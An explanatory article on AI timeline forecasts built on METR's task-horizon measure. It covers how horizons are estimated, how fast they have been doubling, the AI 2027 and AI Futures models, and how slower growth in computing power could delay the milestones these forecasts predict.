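# Which Assumptions Drive AI Timeline Forecasts Based on Task Horizons

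## What do task-horizon timeline models extrapolate?

Task-horizon timeline models extrapolate growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. (An agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps.) The models forecast when AI will be able to do some demanding kind of work, most often the programming or research at an AI company. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, first described the trend in March 2025. It estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human expert needs, before an agent is more likely to fail than succeed. This length is the agent's task horizon, which METR calls its "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds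 for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that it had reached roughly a human working week by November 2026. To make a forecast from this trend, a forecaster picks a horizon that would mark the capability in question, makes an assumption about how the growth will continue, and calculates when the trend will reach that horizon.

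Human working time is an attractive unit because ordinary benchmark scores have no common scale. Researchers can't learn anything about GPT-2 from a test hard enough to separate the models of 2025, and the tests that suited GPT-2 stopped being informative years ago. Kwa and colleagues credit the idea of a human-time scale to Richard Ngo, who in 2023 described a "1-month AGI" as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the task.

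### How METR measures a horizon

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps of software work lasting one to 30 seconds, and 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people one minute to 30 hours. Most of the rest were eight-hour machine-learning engineering problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics chips so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster.

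METR measured how long tasks take by hiring and timing professionals with about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, a type of average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no usable human time.

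Each agent then tries each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. To these results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR's software fits the numbers h and β to each agent's record. Each task in a group of similar tasks gets less weight, so that one large group cannot dominate the result. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), an expression METR (2026) included in a March note on its modelling assumptions.

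Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, its β is about 0.86, and the curve gives it a 20% chance of completing a five-hour task.

The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from 10 to 20 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed that assumption and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere, so some past doublings were easier than others.

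The horizon estimate for any single model is uncertain. In a January note, METR (2026) cited a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But models share much of this error. If the suite's tasks at some length happen to be easy, every model's horizon comes out too high. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's position on it.

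METR has since changed the suite twice. For TH1.1, in January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates generally fell within the earlier error bars. That suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and by May the best models were too capable for it. METR warned on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. TH2 followed in November, in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and still rates difficulty by how long tasks take humans.

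### What a horizon does not mean

An agent's horizon measures how hard a task it can do. METR describes it as the amount of serial human labour that the agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the work takes a person, not how long the agent can run, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Serial labour is work that can't be split among people working at the same time. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Debugging a system in which each repair exposes the next fault counts as a long task because the repairs have to be made in sequence.

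An agent with a two-hour horizon cannot do everything that takes a person two hours. The tasks behind the 2025 forecasts come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have a clear goal that a program can check. The people whose times set the scale were also new to the tasks, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the project is far quicker. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own code as the staff who maintain it.

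Even within the suite, the 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. For example, METR reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for a GPT-5 agent. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent passed every attempt on roughly a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The basic forecast

Given a present horizon, a required horizon and a doubling time, the simplest forecast takes two lines:

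n = log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

time = n × doubling time

The first line counts the doublings still to come and the second converts them into months.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) provides the inputs for the base case. It accompanied AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in 2027. The forecast starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, that of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central value for the required horizon is 1.5 months of working time. At 2,000 working hours to the year, that is 250 hours, or 15,000 minutes, which is 1,000 times the starting horizon. A 1,000-fold increase takes just under ten doublings, or about 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the horizon reaches 250 hours in about December 2028.

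Its successive horizons are 15 minutes, 30 minutes, then 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 hours. The longest task in TH1 or TH1.1 took 30 hours, so the last three doublings, which span more than a year of the forecast, cover task lengths that those suites did not include. The forecaster is extrapolating both a trend over time and the meaning of the measure on tasks longer than any METR had used to fit the curve.

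The forecast time depends on the logarithm of the required horizon, so even very large disagreements about the horizon change the forecast much less. Lifland's central value was ten working years, 80 times Jurkovic's, but the difference is only 6.3 doublings, or 28 months at 4.5 months per doubling. The forecast time is proportional to the doubling time, so a doubling time of seven months instead of 4.5 lengthens the base case from 45 months to 70.

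Errors in the present horizon shrink in the same way. The confidence intervals on METR's horizons often span a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling, or 4.5 months. In the March note, METR also tried other reasonable curves, which raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, or one doubling. Mixing success rates can cause a larger error. Since 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, comparing a present 50% horizon with a requirement at 80% skips 2 to 2.6 doublings and makes the base-case date 9 to 12 months too early.

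### Three models built on the trend

For METR's own extrapolation, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon against its release date, then extended it to 167 hours, one working month. The line reaches that horizon in mid-2029. Starting from o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025, the two-line formula requires 6.5 doublings of seven months each, which gives a date around the start of 2029. This date is earlier because o3 was already above the fitted line.

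Kwa and colleagues tested how robust the date was by perturbing their data thousands of times, for instance by resampling the tasks and adding noise to the human completion times. Their 80% interval starts in mid-2028 and ends in mid-2031 according to the paper's introduction, or mid-2030 according to its discussion. The interval covers only errors in measurement and fitting. They say most of their uncertainty is about whether the trend will change and whether the tasks resemble real work.

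The AI 2027 forecast has a more specific target, the superhuman coder (SC). Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, a company with an SC could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would do the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition excludes deciding which experiments to run.

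The simpler of their two models, time-horizon-extension, adds to the two-line formula. Growth may be exponential, as in the base case, superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, or subexponential, with each taking 10% more. The model also assumes that AI assistance speeds up research along the way. An SC must also be far faster and cheaper than a person, so Lifland and Jurkovic add a median of four months. They subtract a median of 1.2 months because companies may have stronger models in house than the public ones METR tests. Lifland gives significantly more weight to the companion model, benchmarks-and-gaps. In that model, they first forecast when AI will reach a near-maximal score on RE-Bench, then add time for each remaining obstacle to real work at an AI company, such as very large codebases and the lack of ready-made feedback.

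Most of these inputs are ranges, so Lifland and Jurkovic run a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws one value for each input from its range, calculates the date they imply, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting dates give a median and an interval, such as the span of years that contains 80% of them.

In April 2025, the simulation produced a median of 2027 for both forecasters, with 80% intervals that ran to 2033 for Jurkovic and 2039 for Lifland. The base case uses Jurkovic's central values and, with the two adjustments, gives a date near March 2029. Jurkovic's median is more than a year earlier. Most of that difference must come from AI's help with research and the chance that doublings keep getting faster, since little else in the model brings the date forward.

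The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025), a larger model from the group behind AI 2027, ties growth in the task horizon to effective compute rather than calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. Extrapolating against calendar time assumes that investment, chip supply and research staff will keep growing as they have, and the AI Futures Project thinks there is a significant chance that they will not.

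A simplified version shows what the change does. Suppose that the horizon doubles whenever effective compute grows k-fold, and that effective compute grows g-fold each year. Then:

doubling time in years = log k / log g

As an illustration, if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a doubling time of 4.5 months would mean that the horizon doubled with every 2.4-fold increase in effective compute. If growth slowed to 3.2-fold a year, which is half the pace on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time would stretch to nine months, even though each 2.4-fold increase would still double the horizon. The model also includes a feedback loop. Algorithms improve through research effort, which combines human labour, AI labour and computing power for experiments. Better AI adds to that effort, so effective compute and the horizon both grow faster.

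The task horizon drives the forecast only up to the first milestone, the automated coder (AC). Roughly, a leading company with an AC would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. More exactly, an AC given 5% of a present-day company's compute would be as productive on its own as the company's human coders would be without AI. An AC does not need the thirtyfold margins of an SC, so a forecast date for an AC cannot be used as a date for an SC.

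After the AC, progress in the model depends mainly on research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AC that, with 1% of the company's compute, would match the research taste of the company's whole research staff if every member were as skilled as the best one. The last stage runs from the SAR to superintelligence. For comparison with the earlier forecast, the AI Futures Project also computed a date for the SC, which is December 2031 with Lifland's median settings.

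### Where the four assumptions enter

A slightly longer formula has room for what the later models add to METR's line:

time = D₁/m₁ + D₂/m₂ + … + Dₙ/mₙ

Each D is the time one doubling would take at today's pace of AI progress, and each m is the pace of progress when that doubling happens, as a multiple of today's pace. If every D is the same and every m is 1, the sum equals n × doubling time.

The present doubling time sets the first D. The later D's are shorter than the first if doublings speed up. In the AI Futures Model, this depends on a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, and a value below 1 makes each doubling easier than the last. The required horizon determines n, the number of terms in the sum.

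The progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it, enters the model through the m's. Its effect on them is reduced because faster research yields better algorithms but no additional chips. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024. On that split, research at twice today's speed gives an m of only 1.5.

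| | Kwa and colleagues | Lifland and Jurkovic, time-horizon-extension model | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Doubling time | 207 days | 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9) | Follows from growth in effective compute |
| Do doublings speed up? | No | 45% chance (Lifland), 40% (Jurkovic) | Yes, at median settings |
| Required horizon | 167 hours | 20,000 hours (Lifland), 250 hours (Jurkovic) | The forecaster's estimate for an AC |
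| AI help with research | None | Grows on the way to the SC | Extra coding labour and better research taste |
| Central date | Mid-2029, one-month horizon | 2027, SC | December 2031, SC |

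## How fast is the task horizon doubling?

Published estimates of the doubling time range from about three to about seven months, mostly because they cover different periods. METR estimates about seven months for 2019 to early 2025 and a little over four months for models released since 2023. Its latest estimate, from November 2026, is about 3.6 months. Roughly four months best describes the recent pace, although changes in the test tasks explain part of the apparent speed-up.

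### The estimates in order

Kwa and colleagues calculated a long-run doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For horizons measured at an 80% success rate, the doubling time was 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly changes the estimate.

Their data already showed signs of a faster pace. The horizon of o3 was so far above the fitted line that a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 figures, METR's original report suggested a doubling every three to five months for 2024, but had only six data points.

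In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He thought the 2025 figure might reflect a single jump when o3 came out, with progress since then closer to the old rate, and he expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. His yearly figures also depend on dating models by their public release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so he counts the jump towards 2025.

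In January 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 131 days on TH1.1 for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) later fitted METR's data on models released up to April 2026 and found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold each year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues used TH1.1 and TH2 together and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

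| Estimate | Model releases covered | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 | TH1 | 143 days | – |
| Redwood Research | 2024 | TH1 | 185 days | – |
| Redwood Research | January to August 2025 | TH1 | 135 days | – |
| METR | 2023 to 2025 | TH1 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| METR | 2023 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 |
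| METR | 2024 to 2025 | TH1 | 109 days | – |
| METR | 2024 to 2025 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – |
| Malo and colleagues | 2023 to April 2026 | TH1.1 | 129 days | 102–154 |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Through 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | about 110 days | – |

### Long windows and short windows

A long window averages out noise. When a forecaster fits a straight line to N models spread evenly over a period of length T, the standard error of the slope is roughly:

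standard error ≈ σ√12 / (T√N)

Here σ is the typical distance of a model from the line, measured in doublings. If models were released at a steady rate, halving the window would halve both T and N, making the error about 2.8 times as large. The actual increase is smaller because companies have released far more models in recent years than they did around 2019. But a shorter window still increases the error, and a single unusual model such as o3 can change the result considerably.

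A long window may describe a pace that no longer holds. Developers trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 only to predict text, but they also train recent models to reason and use tools through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. GPT-2 is also at the start of the window, where a model has the most influence on the slope. A forecaster who uses the seven-month doubling time assumes that progress in 2019 is a good guide to progress in 2027.

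Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how much the choice of doubling rate can matter even over one year. In January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent rate was faster, and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, revised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

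By November, according to Faisal's report, the best models had reached a horizon of roughly 40 hours, a working week. That is about twice what you would expect from the long-run rate, but well short of Cotra's revised guess. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was a weak basis for a new trend, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, which left few tasks hard enough to measure its limit.

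Later models give better evidence that the pace changed. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to the frontier models released before February 2025 and compared it with the eight models that METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. Greenblatt's single jump could also explain this, since it would have put every later model above the old trend. The growth since o3 is a better test of his explanation. On TH1.1, o3 has a horizon of about two hours. At 210 days per doubling, the best models would have reached about 14 hours by November 2026, 19 months after o3's release. The rise to 40 hours instead took 4.3 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. METR used different tasks for the November measurement, so the comparison is rough, but a threefold gap is larger than any change in a model's horizon when METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1.

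So a trend fitted to recent data describes 2025 and 2026 better than one fitted to the full period. But the recent rate may not last or keep rising. Whether it lasts depends partly on computing power. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the TH1.1 results, four differently shaped curves fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts.

### How a change of tasks changed the slope

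METR's move to TH1.1 shows how much the estimate depends on the tasks. METR dropped 15 of the original 170 tasks, revised some of the others and added 73 new ones. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The two fits used slightly different sets of models, but METR attributes the change to lower horizon estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models.

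The estimated doubling time depends on which task suite is used. Comparing the November 2023 version of GPT-4 with Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months on TH1 and 3.8 months on the newer suite, TH1.1. GPT-4's horizon fell from 8.5 minutes on TH1 to 3.6 minutes on TH1.1, while Opus 4.5's rose from 289 minutes to 320. The gap between the two models therefore grew from a factor of 34 (5.1 doublings) to a factor of 89 (6.5 doublings).

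METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this explained only a small share of the difference. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The TH1.1 result falls inside TH1's interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR cautions that this interval reflects how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the tasks stayed the same.

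The full-period estimate hardly changed, at 196 days on both suites. One reason is that METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their old horizons. Another is that a long window is less sensitive to errors in the newest model's horizon. GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 are about 13 doublings apart, so overestimating Opus 4.5's horizon by one doubling shortens the average doubling time by about 7%. Over a window with only five doublings, the same error shortens it by about 17%.

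This makes the latest estimate hard to compare with the one before. Replacing TH1 with TH1.1 cut METR's estimated doubling time by 34 days. That is more than the drop of about 21 days between the January estimate of 131 days and the November estimate of 110, which added the TH2 tasks. The November estimate is good evidence that growth was still fast, but much weaker evidence that it had sped up since January.

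Smaller details of the analysis also affect the estimated doubling time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme values. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. If only Opus 4.5's horizon fell, and by the full 20%, the doubling time in the GPT-4 comparison would rise from 3.8 months to about 4.0.

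Errors in the human task times affect the slope less than the horizons, since all the models share them. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of these times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The check could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. If so, their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

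There is also reason to distrust growth rates from windows that start in 2023 or 2024. Fithian found that doubling the horizon takes less improvement between 2 and 30 minutes than elsewhere. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range, and the best models left it only around the turn of 2025, so some of the fast growth in those windows came from easier doublings. The rise from o3's two hours to a working week is entirely above that range, so it supports a doubling time near 4.4 months without this problem.

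### Where the two rates lead

Malo and colleagues extended fits from 2019 and 2023 to estimate when each would reach a given task length. The 50% horizon had already reached an eight-hour workday. The highest reading in their data was 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026, but they left it out of the fits because METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable. The same model's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours.

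| Required horizon | Success rate | Fit from 2023 | Fit from 2019 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workweek (40 hours) | 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 | 11 months |
| Workmonth (167 hours) | 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 | 14 months |
| Workmonth (167 hours) | 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 | 23 months |
| Workyear (2,000 hours) | 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 | 31 months |

The gap widens down the table because a longer task or a higher success rate requires more doublings, and each doubling adds the same amount of time to the gap.

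If the best models did reach a task horizon of roughly a working week by November 2026, the predictions in the first row were off by about a month for the fit from 2023 and about a year for the fit from 2019. The doubling time in the slower fit, from 2019, is getting shorter as new models are added. In that fit, going from a workweek to a workmonth takes 12 months, which is just over two doublings, so the doubling time is now closer to six months than seven.

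From the recent fit, Malo and colleagues give an interval of April 2027 to February 2028 for reaching a one-workmonth horizon at 50% success. They resampled only the models, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about METR's tasks. It also leaves out uncertainty about which window to fit, and the longer fit gives a date nine months after the interval ends. METR resamples tasks and attempts but keeps the set of models fixed, so its own intervals leave out uncertainty about the models.

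### Other kinds of task

All these rates describe METR's mix of tasks, and other mixes give different rates. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, about half the 143 days they had found for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspect that the difference comes partly from the estimates of how long the repairs take humans. SWE-bench's estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, and they may be too short, especially for the easier repairs. That would make the weaker models' horizons too short and growth look faster than it is.

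*WeirdML time horizons* reports a slower rate, with a doubling time of about five months on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The analysis uses language models' guesses of how long the tasks take humans, and the author's own estimates for three tasks suggest that those guesses are much too high. The author trusts the trend more than the horizons and considers the trend largely consistent with METR's.

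Across a wider range of work, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If one kind of work has a horizon a hundred times shorter than another's but the same doubling time, it trails by 6.6 doublings, which is two years at 3.6 months per doubling and nearly four years at seven months. Kwa and colleagues saw the same pattern within their suite when they scored tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as whether the task is novel or takes place in a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

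The recent acceleration may be less general. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI looked for it in several measures of AI capability and found it in three, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. Epoch AI found no such change on WeirdML, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If checkable answers explain the faster pace, a four-month doubling time may apply to coding tasks with automatic tests but be too short for research work that a person has to judge.

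Some evidence from inside OpenAI supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the 80% horizon on the company's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. But at METR's latest rate, that period would contain only about one doubling, which measurement noise could easily hide or exaggerate.

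### The effect on the base case

The base case uses Lifland and Jurkovic's inputs and ends at an 80% horizon of 250 hours. Its doubling time of 4.5 months gives a wait of 45 months, until December 2028. A doubling time of seven months lengthens the wait to 70 months and moves the date to January 2031. METR's newer estimates bring the date forward. The wait is 43 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days, 36 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and 29 months if it doubles every 89 days, as METR found for models since 2024. That last rate would put the date in August 2027.

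The remaining wait is proportional to the doubling time. Across METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, the estimated wait of 43 months could be as short as 35 months or as long as 53.

For the same reason, the dispute over windows matters less as the required horizon gets closer. In the April 2026 model that Malo and colleagues cite, the 50% horizon was 5.6 times as long as the 80% horizon. The best models' 50% horizon reached a working week in November 2026. If the ratio still held then, their 80% horizon was about seven hours, or about five doublings short of 250 hours. Those doublings would take about 18 months at the latest rate and 36 at the long-run rate. Choosing between these rates moved the base-case date by 34 months in March 2025, but by only about 17 in November 2026.

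## Can the recent pace last if growth in computing power slows?

The recent pace probably can't last long if growth in computing power slows, unless faster progress in algorithms makes up the difference. A forecast in calendar time assumes that computing power and research staff will keep growing as they have. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. When the task horizon and all its possible causes grow at steady rates, the date predicts the horizon as well as any of those causes does, but it will stop doing so if the real cause slows down.

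### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if computing power were the main cause. Their model has two equations. The first makes the horizon depend on effective compute:

horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation gives the rate at which algorithms improve, in proportional terms:

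growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

E is the computing power spent on experiments, λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. When algorithms improve faster than this, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows them down. When they improve more slowly, the extra experiments speed them up. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that the growth rate of A gets halfway to its steady level within months, so slower growth in experiments soon slows progress in algorithms.

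If companies also keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, the two equations combine into one:

horizon growth = e × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Growth rates are logarithmic, so going from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as halving. Horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so e must have been constant too. If e stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of horizons, so their doubling time rises from seven months to 14.

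To check whether e is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so differences in their horizons should come from compute. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after correcting for how well each model's size suited its training data. But the largest models fell somewhat below the line, and many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

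### How long the delays could be

The model bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. Under these projections, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. The model then gives a 50% horizon of one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the seven-month trend continues. An 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than the trend implies, while a 50% horizon of one week arrives only two years later.

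The delays differ because longer horizons and higher success rates are reached later in any scenario, so more of the progress towards them happens after growth in compute has slowed. The delays would be longer if each increase in compute brought a smaller gain than the last, and there are hints of this in the largest Llama and Qwen models. Under that assumption, the delay for the one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

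All of this assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving algorithms at an accelerating rate without more computing power. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would hold only until such a process began. Adding human researchers makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

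Progress sped up in 2026, and by November the best models had roughly reached a one-week horizon, earlier than projected and before any slowdown in compute growth like the one OpenAI projects. If the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, they would reach a working month in mid-2027, also before the slowdown. A later drop in compute growth can delay only the milestones that models haven't reached by then.

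### How fast compute is growing now

The model takes as input the growth rate of research and development compute (training plus experiments) at the companies that build the best models. Most published figures measure something else, so Whitfill and colleagues had to reconstruct the series for OpenAI from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI has separated spending on this kind of compute from other compute spending.

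Total compute at the leading companies is the nearest widely available substitute, though it includes compute used to serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year.

The latest spending figures show no sharp slowdown. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, reported that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It is uncertain how much computing power this spending buys, because chips get cheaper for the same performance each year, but rental prices rose by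 about 30% in early 2026.

The world's supply of chips is growing more slowly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and might reflect a gap between two chip generations. The recent figure of 4.6-fold growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents is a poor guide here because it mainly measures how much work existing models can do.

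The leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply only if their share of it rises. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and grew fourfold a year while the world total grew threefold, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. For them to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. Epoch AI expects that spending to be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and thinks it could keep growing that fast only if AI greatly sped up the whole economy.

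However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to hold back the leading companies. Slower growth in computing power would not stop progress, since companies could still add chips and train new models.

If growth in the companies' research compute slowed from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which chip sales are growing, horizon growth would slow by about a third under the model. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become 5.4 months, and one of seven months would become 10.6.

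### Was reinforcement learning a one-time gain?

The model's fixed ratio between compute and horizons fits the years before 2024 better than the years since, when horizon growth has sped up without a matching increase in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms were becoming about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37 times. If compute grows fourfold a year and e is still 0.454, as they estimated, algorithms would have to become about 40 times as efficient each year for horizons to double every 3.6 months. Either algorithms have improved far faster than before, or newer training methods lengthen horizons more for each increase in compute.

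Reinforcement learning could explain the recent faster progress. Epoch AI estimates that growth in its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of models trained to reason and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

If reinforcement learning is the cause, the fast pace may be inherently temporary. Reinforcement learning began as a small share of training compute, so companies could expand it much faster than the total. Suppose that total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts at 3% of it. A company that expands reinforcement learning sixteenfold a year raises the share to 12% after one year and 48% after two. It can't do the same in the third year, because that would take almost twice its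 total training compute. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute.

When this happened, the extra speed would end, but the gains already made would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would be about nine times as long as if it had doubled every seven months, a lead equal to almost two years of progress at the old rate. Kwa and colleagues had cautioned that training models to act as agents could change the trend.

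If this argument is right, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November 2026, when METR's estimate of the doubling time was the shortest it had published for any window longer than two years. That is evidence against an early end to the gain, but growth could still slow in 2027. Companies may still be expanding reinforcement learning, or another source of progress may have replaced it.

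One possible cause of the recent pace is temporary. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which appeared in spring 2026, was a large advance on earlier models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that the advance might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep up.

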